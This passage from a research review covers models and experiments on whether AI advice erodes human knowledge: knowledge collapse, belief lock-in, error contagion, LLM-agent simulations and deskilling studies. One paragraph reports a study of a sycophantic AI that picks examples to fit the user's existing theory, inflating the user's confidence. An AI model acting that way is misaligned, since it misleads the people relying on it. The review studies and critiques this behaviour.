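A larger stock *X* raises the left side of the condition, so people study harder when they have more general knowledge to apply. Better AI advice raises *Y*, which lowers *g*(*Y*) and makes studying less worthwhile. *P* does not appear in the condition because nobody considers how their effort benefits others.

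The stock that the next group inherits, *X*′, follows from the law of motion

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *P* · *e*) + Σ².

The community adds its new findings, *P* · *e*, to its existing stock of knowledge, *X*. The world then changes, which adds Σ² to the uncertainty, 1/*X*. If nobody made any effort, the uncertainty would grow by Σ² every period and the stock would shrink towards zero.

### The tipping point

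The value of α determines how strongly people respond to incentives. If the return to effort falls by 1%, they cut their effort by about 1/(α − 1) percent. This number is called the elasticity of effort, and it is 5 when α = 1.2.

When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is very small, *G*(*X*) is roughly proportional to the square root of *X*, which makes the effort people choose proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). The effort needed to keep the stock steady is proportional to *X*². At α = 1.2, the exponent for people's chosen effort is 2.5, so halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter of its former level but cuts the effort people make to about 18%, and the stock shrinks further. At α = 1.5, halving the stock only halves people's effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers.

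The dividing line is α − 1 = 1/4, or an elasticity of 4. When α − 1 is below 1/4, collapse is locally stable, which means that a society with very little general knowledge eventually loses it all. There may then be two possible long-run outcomes, a high stock of general knowledge or none, with a tipping point between them. Which one a society reaches depends on the stock it starts with (path dependence). More accurate AI advice lowers the high stock and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that level of accuracy, every starting point leads to collapse.

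When α − 1 is above 1/4, there is no trap, and any stock above zero recovers to a single high level. More accurate AI still lowers this level, which approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection, because nobody has a private reason to learn when advice is perfect.

### A worked example

The values in the table above illustrate how the model behaves, and nobody has estimated them from data. The payoff below is the chance of getting both guesses right, minus a very small penalty for effort. The society starts at the high steady state it would have without AI.

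| Precision of AI advice | High steady state of *X* | Tipping point | Payoff when AI arrives | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | None | None | 0.70 | 0 |

Without AI, people get the general guess right 90% of the time and the specific one 68% of the time, and the product of the two is 0.61. AI advice with a precision of 0.1 raises the rate for the specific guess to 71%, so people gain at once. But it also lowers the return to effort by about 9%, and if the elasticity is 5, people cut their effort by 39%. The stock of general knowledge then falls, which discourages effort further, until people make little more than a third of their original effort. They now get the general guess right only 81% of the time, and this loss outweighs the gain from the advice. The tipping point, the stock below which general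 knowledge collapses, also nearly triples. If a society's stock had fallen to 0.08, perhaps after a war, it would recover without AI but collapse with it.

At a precision of 0.5, collapse is the only remaining outcome, but the first people to use the AI would see no sign of it. Their payoff rises to 0.70, and the next three groups get 0.67, 0.64 and 0.62, all more than they would get without AI. The fifth group gets 0.60, which is less. The decline then slows, and after fifty periods the payoff is still about 0.3. The model doesn't specify how long a period lasts, so we can't tell from it whether collapse would take decades or many centuries.

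Greater accuracy can eventually lower welfare because improving advice that is already good adds little, while losing general knowledge does more harm the less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues show that long-run welfare generally rises with accuracy up to some level and falls beyond it. In this example the best level is zero, so even slightly useful AI does harm in the long run. That result depends heavily on how well people pool what they learn. If *P* were ten times larger, AI with a precision of 0.5 would lower the stock of general knowledge from about 7.0 to 2.7, but people would still make better decisions in the long run, with the payoff rising from 0.68 to 0.70.

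### AI that pools or creates general knowledge

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that textbooks, forums and search engines already pool general knowledge well, so AI adds nothing to it. They relax this assumption in two extensions.

In one extension of the model, more accurate AI also pools human findings better. The stock of general knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes perfect, unless pooling improves fast enough. At α = 1.2, preventing this would eventually require pooling to improve by about 28% for each extra 0.1 of precision. In the other extension, AI discovers general knowledge itself at a fixed rate, so the stock can't fall to zero, though it still falls as advice improves. Acemoglu and colleagues think such discovery is realistic where a computer can check the answer, as in board games or formal proofs, and less so where checking is slow or costly.

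They conclude that their main results still hold when AI makes discoveries, but for that case they prove only results about knowledge and effort, not that people end up worse off. In the worked example, suppose AI adds 0.1 to the precision of general knowledge each period, about a tenth of what people add when there is no AI. If its advice also became perfect, people would stop learning, the stock of general knowledge would settle at about 0.95, and the payoff would be 0.67, compared with 0.61 without AI. With advice at a precision of 0.5, the same inflow would give a payoff of only about 0.55. At least with these numbers, a modest contribution from AI is therefore enough to overturn the most pessimistic result, although the payoff may fall before it rises as AI advice improves.

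A society in that position would depend on AI for both kinds of knowledge. This dependence doesn't lower the payoff, which measures only whether decisions are right.

### Better pooling or less accurate advice

Better pooling of what people learn is the remedy with the clearest support in the model. It always raises long-run welfare and makes the high steady state easier to keep. In the example, a tenfold improvement in pooling raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable from about 0.18 to about 0.73. But the benefits diminish. When pooling is already very good, this threshold grows only with the logarithm of pooling, so each tenfold improvement adds about the same amount.

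The more controversial remedy is to deliberately make AI advice less accurate by adding noise to it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a two-phase policy in which a regulator first suppresses the advice entirely until people have rebuilt the stock of general knowledge, then allows it with a permanent cap on its accuracy. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, both phases are generally necessary. In the paper itself, however, the first phase is unnecessary if the stock is high enough to begin with.

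The model also understates the losses a moratorium would cause in practice. The paper compares policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so a temporary loss does not affect the result, however many people bear it. A real regulator would have to tell patients that their diagnoses will be worse this year so that their grandchildren can have better medicine.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add practical objections to capping AI accuracy. No developer wants to degrade its own product, and one that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. An effective cap would also need international agreement on how to measure accuracy, which has many dimensions. They see more scope for limits within particular professions that already have rules on giving advice. They prefer to strengthen the institutions that pool and check human knowledge, such as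 universities, professional bodies and open repositories, which a country can fund without waiting for others to act.

In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer proposes a similar remedy but doubts that governments will adopt it. Markets pay well for predictions about a particular person and poorly for replication and public reasoning, so the imbalance in the model already exists in the economy. Fetzer argues that the United States profits from this imbalance and would resist reform. The point about incentives is plausible, but the geopolitical argument is conjecture, as Fetzer partly acknowledges.

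### Objections to the assumptions

Kallel and El Louadi accept that the externality is real but dispute how widely the model's conclusions apply. Among other things, they object that the model fixes two types of knowledge in advance. If AI makes some skills obsolete while creating new ones, such as framing a problem well or judging a machine's output, a model that counts only the old skills will overestimate the loss. The objection is fair, but they concede that nobody knows whether the new skills would make up for the old ones.

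Their objection about AI's own discoveries is stronger. They cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins, as a source of general knowledge that biologists now share. They say the model sets AI's contribution to zero, which is true of the basic version, but they overlook the extension on AI discoveries. Even there, Acemoglu and colleagues hold the rate of discovery fixed while advice improves, though in practice better systems may well discover more. AI may also help people share what they know, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a report that others can read.

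The trap depends most on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. An elasticity above 4 is a strong response. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to respond much less, because licensing, liability and professional pride keep them learning even when a machine answers well. Effort may be more elastic where people learn only to get a task done. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the elasticity by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times, but they warn that this would capture the short-run response, not the long-run one that matters in the model.

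An average elasticity could also mislead in the other direction. In a further extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let contributions to general knowledge fall faster or slower than effort. If people who halve their effort cut their public contributions to a quarter, an elasticity above 2 is enough to make collapse stable. Contributions could fall faster than effort if writing up solutions for strangers is the first thing people give up. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release fits that pattern, but it is evidence from only one forum and does not measure the elasticity.

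Kallel and El Louadi also think that a low elasticity would make the problem largely disappear. A low elasticity would remove the trap, but in the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, very accurate advice would still reduce general knowledge and welfare. Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing whether AI advice gets worse as human knowledge declines, which they treat as the model's most distinctive prediction. That prediction follows from their own simplified version. In the basic model, the advice stays just as accurate but becomes useless because people lack the general knowledge to apply it.

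Kallel and El Louadi finally point to past false alarms. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics had similar fears about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this record should lower confidence in new predictions of decline, but they admit that AI may be different because it can take over the reasoning itself. The record therefore justifies caution about the model, but it can't settle whether the alarm about AI is also false.

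Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is an identical learner who lives for one period. Real societies have experienced people, such as senior doctors and grandparents, who pass on knowledge because they care about the people who depend on them or about their profession. AI advice gives them little reason to stop. Robbins points out that any steady inflow of knowledge removes the zero-knowledge trap, just as AI discoveries do. This is correct, but today's experts learned as novices by working through cases themselves. If novices stop doing that, there may be fewer experienced people a generation later, so the inflow may depend on AI more than Robbins assumes.

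The assumption that context-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge seems at least as vulnerable. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still benefit from being told which pill to take and when. In the model, the advice would not help her, because she would also have to guess the general number herself and would fail. The assumption better fits a doctor who must interpret an AI's findings than someone who follows a correct instruction. If AI increasingly gives complete instructions, people may still stop learning, but their decisions need not get worse. The danger would be that they don't notice when the instructions are wrong.

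### Models with other mechanisms

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, losing knowledge makes people learn less. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes a model with the opposite feedback. People can put effort into finding out a fact themselves, or ask an AI with almost no effort. The AI learns from what people write, and some facts change between versions of the AI. As more people rely on the AI, more of its training text repeats old answers, and it becomes less reliable. Finding facts out then becomes worthwhile again, so some people always continue to do it.

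The system settles when the AI is just reliable enough that people are indifferent between relying on it and learning for themselves. If being right is worth 1 and learning the answer reduces that payoff by 0.3, the AI ends up right 70% of the time. Everyone then gets an average payoff of 0.7, the same as before the AI existed. The early gains disappear, but there is no collapse. When people differ in how hard they find learning, some of the gain survives and goes to those who find it hardest. In Le's example of this case, the average payoff is 0.84 with AI and 0.70 without it.

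Le also finds that making answers easy to check is a stable way to keep more of the gain. If checking an answer reduces the payoff by 0.05, and people find out for themselves only when the answer is wrong, the average payoff rises to about 0.93. This supports the case for tools that trace claims to their sources, though Le derived the result mathematically and confirmed it in simulations but did not test it on real users.

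The two models differ mainly in how learning works. In Le's model, anyone who makes the effort to learn finds the truth, however little other people know. This fits separate facts, such as whether a shop has moved. In the other model, a person's own study is less useful when the shared stock of knowledge is small. This fits fields like medicine or engineering, where each generation builds on the last. Knowledge collapse is therefore a more serious possibility in such fields than for facts that people can look up or observe directly.

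An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), models how AI could narrow what the public believes. LLMs tend to give answers typical of their training data, so rare ideas and minority views seldom appear. In Peterson's simulation, people choose between cheaper AI content drawn from this narrower range and more expensive sources that cover the full range. If many choose the AI content, public beliefs become narrower than the truth, and people may come to think that the neglected ideas were never worth much. When AI content was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

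In Peterson's model, this can happen even while people keep learning, if they all draw on the same part of the available knowledge. People can prevent this if enough of them realise that rare knowledge is valuable, because they will then make the effort to consult the full range of sources and bring neglected ideas back into use. But people who have seen only the centre of the distribution may not know what they are missing. The 2.3 figure comes from the simulation's default settings and is not an estimate for any real society.

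## Models of beliefs passing between people and AI

People can keep learning and still end up with false beliefs if they lose track of where their evidence came from. Suppose a shopkeeper posts online her guess that closing the high street would cut trade by a fifth. A company then trains an AI model on posts like hers. When she asks the model about street closures, it answers that trade usually falls by about a fifth. She takes this as a second opinion and grows surer, although the answer partly repeats what she wrote. If she then posts a firmer version and a later model learns from that, her original guess counts a third time.

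The same mistake can happen on a smaller scale within a single conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an AI that picks examples to fit whatever theory the user already holds. A user who treats these examples as new evidence becomes more confident with each one, even though the AI would have supplied such examples whether or not the theory was true. On this account, this can happen even if the user is unbiased and has no wish to be proved right.

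### The threshold for lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop for a whole population. One AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number, and each makes a new, noisy observation of it every round. Each has a private belief, which is the average of their own observations, and a combined belief, which also takes into account what others report. Users receive reports only from the AI, which receives reports from all of them.

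Two weights describe how much they rely on each other. The AI gives each user's combined belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's combined belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own, and a weight of 0.4 means counting it at 40% of its stated confidence. If we measure confidence by the number of independent observations that would justify it, then after round *t*

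user's confidence = *t* + λ₂ × (AI's confidence one round earlier)

AI's confidence = *t* + (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × (each user's confidence one round earlier).

The users mistakenly treat the AI's report as independent of their own beliefs. Each round trip between the users and the AI multiplies the weight of old evidence by (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is above 1, the weight of the recycled evidence grows exponentially, while real observations add up steadily. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the true value. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true value.

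With 10 users and one AI, if the users and the AI each give the other a trust weight of 0.4, the product is 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and a false belief locks in. If users lower their trust in the AI to 0.2, the product is 0.8 and they recover the truth. The table compares a user's confidence in the two cases with the number of observations that the whole group, including the AI, has made.

| Round | Observations by the whole group | User's confidence, λ₂ = 0.4 | User's confidence, λ₂ = 0.2 |
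|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 110 | 88 | 27 |
| 20 | 220 | 1,237 | 76 |

By round 20, a user with the higher level of trust is as sure as if she had seen 1,237 independent observations, although only 220 exist. Her private average still moves towards the truth, but it makes up a shrinking part of what she believes. Overconfidence can also occur below the threshold. When λ₂ is 0.2, the AI's confidence eventually grows by the equivalent of 25 observations a round, more than twice the 11 that the group makes.

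A "false" belief here is any belief that is not exactly right, even if it is very close. In the 0.4 case, the equations give a typical final error of about 0.12 times the error in one observation. If each user had a thermometer that was typically wrong by one degree, the group would settle about an eighth of a degree from the true temperature. It would be about as accurate if it pooled the observations from its first six or seven rounds perfectly and ignored all later ones. A user who never consulted the AI would be more accurate than the group after about 75 rounds.

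The consequences would be worse if the early observations shared a bias, or if the true value, which the model holds fixed, changed later. If the temperature dropped by ten degrees after lock-in, the new readings would hardly affect the group's belief, because the recycled old ones would outweigh them.

### How realistic the threshold is

The threshold for lock-in depends heavily on how the AI combines what users tell it. In the model, the AI adds up users' confidence, so more users make lock-in easier. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough. If the AI instead averages its users, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ > 1, meaning that users trust the AI more than themselves. This is a much stronger requirement, though many people might meet it on subjects they know little about, such as tax law.

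Neither averaging nor adding is quite right. Averaging gives ten people's separate observations the weight of one. Adding is correct only if the ten people are independent, and they no longer are once they have all listened to the same AI. Qiu and colleagues accept that the condition may fail in very large groups, because people can give a poll of five million strangers less weight than a conversation with five friends.

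The general theorem covers any group, with or without an AI. Three friends who each gave each of the other two a weight of 0.6 would also lock in, since their shared confidence would grow by a factor of 1.2 every round. If people combined opinions this way, most close friends would become endlessly more certain of whatever they discussed. Some do, but people often recognize their own earlier remarks when a friend repeats them, which the model does not account for. Such repetition may be harder to notice with an AI, which seldom shows whose posts shaped an answer.

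AI systems might learn to discount repetition themselves. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to respond to where reports came from instead of how many there were. Compared with ordinary training on the task, this cut the drift in the models' beliefs after eight rounds of relayed reports by 89–91%, and errors in responding to new evidence by 41–44%. However, the models received a record of each report's origin, which most text on the internet lacks.

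AI can also learn from sources other than users' opinions, including measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code. Qiu and colleagues say that independent sources and human fact-checking work against lock-in, but leave open how strongly. In their equations, outside evidence alone does not prevent lock-in above the threshold, because the recycled evidence outweighs the observation the AI makes for itself every round. Better outside evidence would bring the locked-in belief closer to the truth, but preventing lock-in would require the AI to give its users' beliefs less weight.

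Qiu and colleagues also extend the proof to trust that varies between people and over time, as long as it changes slowly and the product stays above 1. The second condition matters for claims about decades. If users in the example lowered their trust from 0.4 to 0.2 after lock-in, the weight of the old evidence would shrink by a fifth every two rounds, and new observations would gradually correct the belief. So the false belief is permanent only if people never come to trust the AI less, however often their own experience contradicts it.

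### How often an AI retrains, and on whom

Two of the economists behind the knowledge-collapse model also studied this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, each person starts with a single private clue and gets no new evidence. People repeatedly move towards the average belief of those they listen to and towards the answer of an AI that retrains on everyone's current beliefs. They always reach a consensus. The paper examines how far that consensus lies from the simple average of the original clues, which is the best possible estimate.

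Suppose the population has a majority twice the size of the minority. Ideally the majority would have 67% of the influence on the consensus. But people listen more to their own group, which gives the majority extra influence even without AI. If links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups, the majority's share is 76%. With extreme segregation it approaches 80%.

The next case adds an AI that gives the two groups the correct two-to-one weight in training. The results below, calculated from the paper's formula, show the majority's share of influence when the AI keeps 1% or 99% of its previous answer at each update.

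| Weight people give the AI | Fast updating (keeps 1%) | Slow updating (keeps 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in both groups | 71% | 67% |
| 0.1 in the majority, 0.9 in the minority | 79% | 67% |

The slow AI brings the consensus close to the ideal in both cases, because it preserves what people thought before they influenced one another. The fast AI helps in the first case but does harm in the second, when the minority takes most of its views from an AI that reflects a population dominated by the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if updating is fast enough, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of segregation and AI use they consider. Giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it can overcorrect at low levels and backfire at high ones.

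Slow updating has an advantage partly because, in the model, nothing new happens after the first round, so the AI has no reason to update. In a changing world, a slow AI would give people outdated answers, and the best updating speed would depend on how quickly the facts change compared with how quickly people copy the AI.

The paper's result on local systems relies less on this assumption. Suppose one town knows about fishing and another about mining. If each subject has its own AI, which learns only from the town with first-hand knowledge, beliefs on both subjects improve. If a single AI replaces them and uses one set of training weights for the two towns, beliefs on at least one subject get worse, because the weights that suit fishing don't suit mining. Real general-purpose models might avoid this by weighting sources differently for each subject, though the developer would have to know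 who is well informed about what.

An AI can also shift a consensus without learning from its users. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a fixed AI alters people's opinions as it passes them on, and the direction of its bias affects where group opinion settles. With several AI systems, people might not converge on one belief. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that models diverge as people with different politics train them through feedback.

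### Errors that spread and return

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track errors instead of beliefs. In each round, people pass errors on to one another, the AI adds its own, and then the AI retrains on a mixture of old data and whatever is circulating. Errors die out if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1.

Here α is how much errors multiply as people repeat them, μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget, and κ is the share of AI errors that a regulator filters out. If the left side is above 1, small errors grow without limit. How much old data the AI keeps when it retrains doesn't affect this condition, whereas updating speed is important in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

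Bos and Bosi conclude that regulators need to filter more as AI spreads, but their own condition doesn't require this if a society is stable without AI. Suppose people multiply errors by 1.1 and catch 20% of them. Without AI, the left side of the condition is 0.88. If AI supplies 30% of information with no filter, the left side falls to 0.86, because AI displaces some of the human gossip that multiplies errors. The part in square brackets is a weighted average of α and a number no greater than 1, so adding AI can't make a stable society unstable, and the minimum filter is zero.

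The exception is when AI makes people check less. If they caught only 5% of errors in the same example, the left side would rise to 1.02 and errors would start to grow. Bos and Bosi allow for this later in the paper by letting people decide how much effort to put into checking. They assume that checking becomes less rewarding as AI content becomes more common and less accurate. But people who keep finding mistakes in an AI's answers may instead start to check more of them.

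Errors can also persist in a stable society. If the AI has a constant flaw that retraining never removes, the average error in the example with 20% checking settles at about 63% of the AI's own error. Segregated networks don't change the condition for stability, but they let errors last longer within each group. Where a few platforms or accounts have most of the influence, filtering them reduces the risk more than spreading the same effort evenly.

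### A hundred simulated people

To see whether lock-in could happen in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated it with 100 agents, each played by OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-Nano model. The agents began with short opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. There were four topics:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
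- whether population decline is good for future young people
- whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't retire after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, which had received the group's opinions, and then updated their own. Another model scored each opinion between 0 and 1 according to which extreme it was closer to. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Some agents reversed their position. One agent's opinion changed from concern about a shrinking workforce to the view that well-managed population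 decline would benefit future generations.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They told agents that the authority had expertise, assigned them a level of trust in it, limited their answers to fewer than ten words and added that "you must take a unambiguous stance". An agent that follows these instructions can't easily stay in the middle. The formal model doesn't predict extremes, since a group that only averaged its opinions would have stayed near 0.5. The move to 0.9 must therefore come from something else, such as the instructions or the language model's own leanings. The simulation also couldn't show whether the agents would have resisted new evidence, because it never introduced any.

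Simulated people also disagree less than real people, which is the difference that matters most here. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that simulated people reproduced the main effects of human experiments well, with a correlation of 0.915 between simulated and human effect sizes, but their responses varied 20 to 300 times less. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) attributes this partly to language models' tendency to give their most probable answers. One hundred copies of the same model may therefore converge partly because they are copies. A real town includes people who distrust experts on principle, people who never change their minds and people who enjoy disagreeing.

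When language models simulate a group, it is also hard to find out why the group behaved as it did. In an older kind of simulation, the researcher writes the rule that each agent follows and can trace the group's behaviour back to it. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that realistic conversation between language models makes this connection harder to see. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts such simulations for exploring ideas but asks for stronger validation before anyone uses them to explain or predict.

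Simulations are still useful for finding ideas to test on people. A researcher could run the same 200 rounds with an authority that shows minority views, or one that ignores the group's opinions, and then try the most promising version on volunteers. But a round has no fixed length in real time, so 200 rounds could represent 200 conversations in a month or decades of model releases.

### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

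Laboratory experiments have found that AI can amplify people's biases, but often in artificial tasks such as classifying images. Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to be automated, then used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and select the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

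The main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in a tree that places related concepts on neighbouring branches. It runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the diversity of users' messages fell over time, and whether its trend bent downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The second test assumes that most other influences change gradually, so they should not cause a sudden bend on the day of a switch.

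On value-laden topics, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The authors suggest that people may have switched models for some kinds of task, though they doubt this explains the gap on value-laden topics. The trend in diversity on those topics bent downwards at all three version switches for which they had data, but for the last GPT-3.5 switch, the other measures of diversity gave weak or conflicting results.

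Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the changes didn't just reflect different people arriving. All six estimates of the effect of a new version on an individual's diversity were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure on value-laden topics was not significant (*p* = 0.07).

Even a clear bend would not show that the loop caused it. A new version also differs from the old one in style, ability and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask about from the day of the switch. For the loop to be the cause, the new version must have learned from users' earlier beliefs and passed them back. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their own chatbots.

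The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they believe. Someone who asks only about abortion for a month has narrowed her topics, but she may be hearing every side of the argument for the first time. Someone else may ask about twenty moral questions and accept the AI's view on each. This data would count the first case as a loss of diversity and the second as a gain.

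## Laboratory experiments on individual reasoning

Experiments can directly measure how well people reason without a chatbot, which records of chatbot conversations don't show. Experimenters usually assign people at random to do a series of tasks with or without AI, then give everyone the same final tasks without AI. Because the assignment is random, any reliable difference in the final scores should come from having had AI earlier.

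The final tasks measure unassisted performance, but a gap in scores can be hard to interpret. The people without AI spend the first phase practising, which helps them on the final tasks. If the AI users score lower at the end, they may have lost some ability, or they may have stayed the same while the others improved.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4. About half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After roughly ten minutes the assistant disappeared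 without warning, and three more problems followed. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for wrong answers, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

The second experiment also used fractions, with a better method, and the third used reading comprehension. Each reading question presented two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether video-game tournaments are a sport, and asked how one text's author would respond to the other. The reading task is the closest of the three to deliberation, since the reader has to follow an argument and see what counts against it. The table gives the results for the final problems.

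| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had lost the AI solved fewer problems than people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment chance could easily explain that difference (*p* = 0.24).

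The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants without AI failed the practice requirement, but those with AI could meet it by copying answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left a stronger group without AI for comparison. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead based the exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took before anyone had AI. This removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap was 6 points. On a three-problem test, that is one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. Other details of the method also changed, so the exclusion rule may not account for the whole difference between 16 and 6.

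Skipped problems counted as wrong, so some of the gap comes from people giving up and the rest from mistakes. In the second experiment, people who had used AI were right on about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for people who had not.

### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results for people who never had the assistant, who solved 77% and skipped 7%.

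These figures suggest that hints do little harm, but they don't prove it, because participants chose how to use the assistant. People who want answers may care less about fractions than people who want hints. The 37 people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the people who never had one, although neither group had any help from AI. Those who ignored it were probably keener on fractions, or better at them. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, which could hardly show who would persist with hard ones. A firmer test would randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints and others to one that gives only answers.

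### Essays written with a chatbot

In the widely reported *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 students from universities around Boston write essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The students had 20 minutes for each essay, on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. They wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

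Connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked, was strongest in the students who wrote without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions. When former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their connectivity rose but stayed below that of students who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible lasting harm "cognitive debt".

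Only the fourth session tests what happens once the AI is gone, and it is the weakest part of the study. The students wrote on a topic they had already written about. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, pointed out in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that this may draw on different mental resources from writing about something new. The sample was also very small, at 18 people. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but 18 people would also be far too few for a looser one.

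Stanković and colleagues also question the statistics. The analysis involved up to 1,000 separate tests on pairs of electrodes, and the paper doesn't make clear how it allowed for the false positives that so many tests produce. A "significant connection" in the paper is a link that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of these links doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

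Even with better statistics, it would be unclear what the measurements mean. Kosmyna told Scientific American that higher connectivity can mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain". Participants' trouble quoting their essays is also less alarming than it sounds, since few people would remember sentences that ChatGPT had written for them. Students who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as students without tools. As Stanković and colleagues argue, this doesn't fit well with the idea that people build up more cognitive debt the more they rely on tools.

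There is better evidence that AI summaries can reduce what people learn. In an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025), which Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is AI making us stupid?*, people read up on a topic using either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. The AI users had learned less, and their advice was shorter, less distinctive and less helpful. Melumad and Yun think this is because people who search have to open links and combine what they find, whereas an AI does this for its users. The AI users also spent less time on the topic, so they may have learned as much per minute as the others.

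There is less evidence on learning to program. Liu and colleagues list Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) among earlier work on deskilling, but note that its sample was small. Learning less could matter even if programmers always had AI, because they have to check the code it writes.

### Following a wrong answer

People may accept a wrong answer from an AI even when they could have found the right one themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They define it as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term* gives a typical example: if 5 machines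 take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people first think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes.

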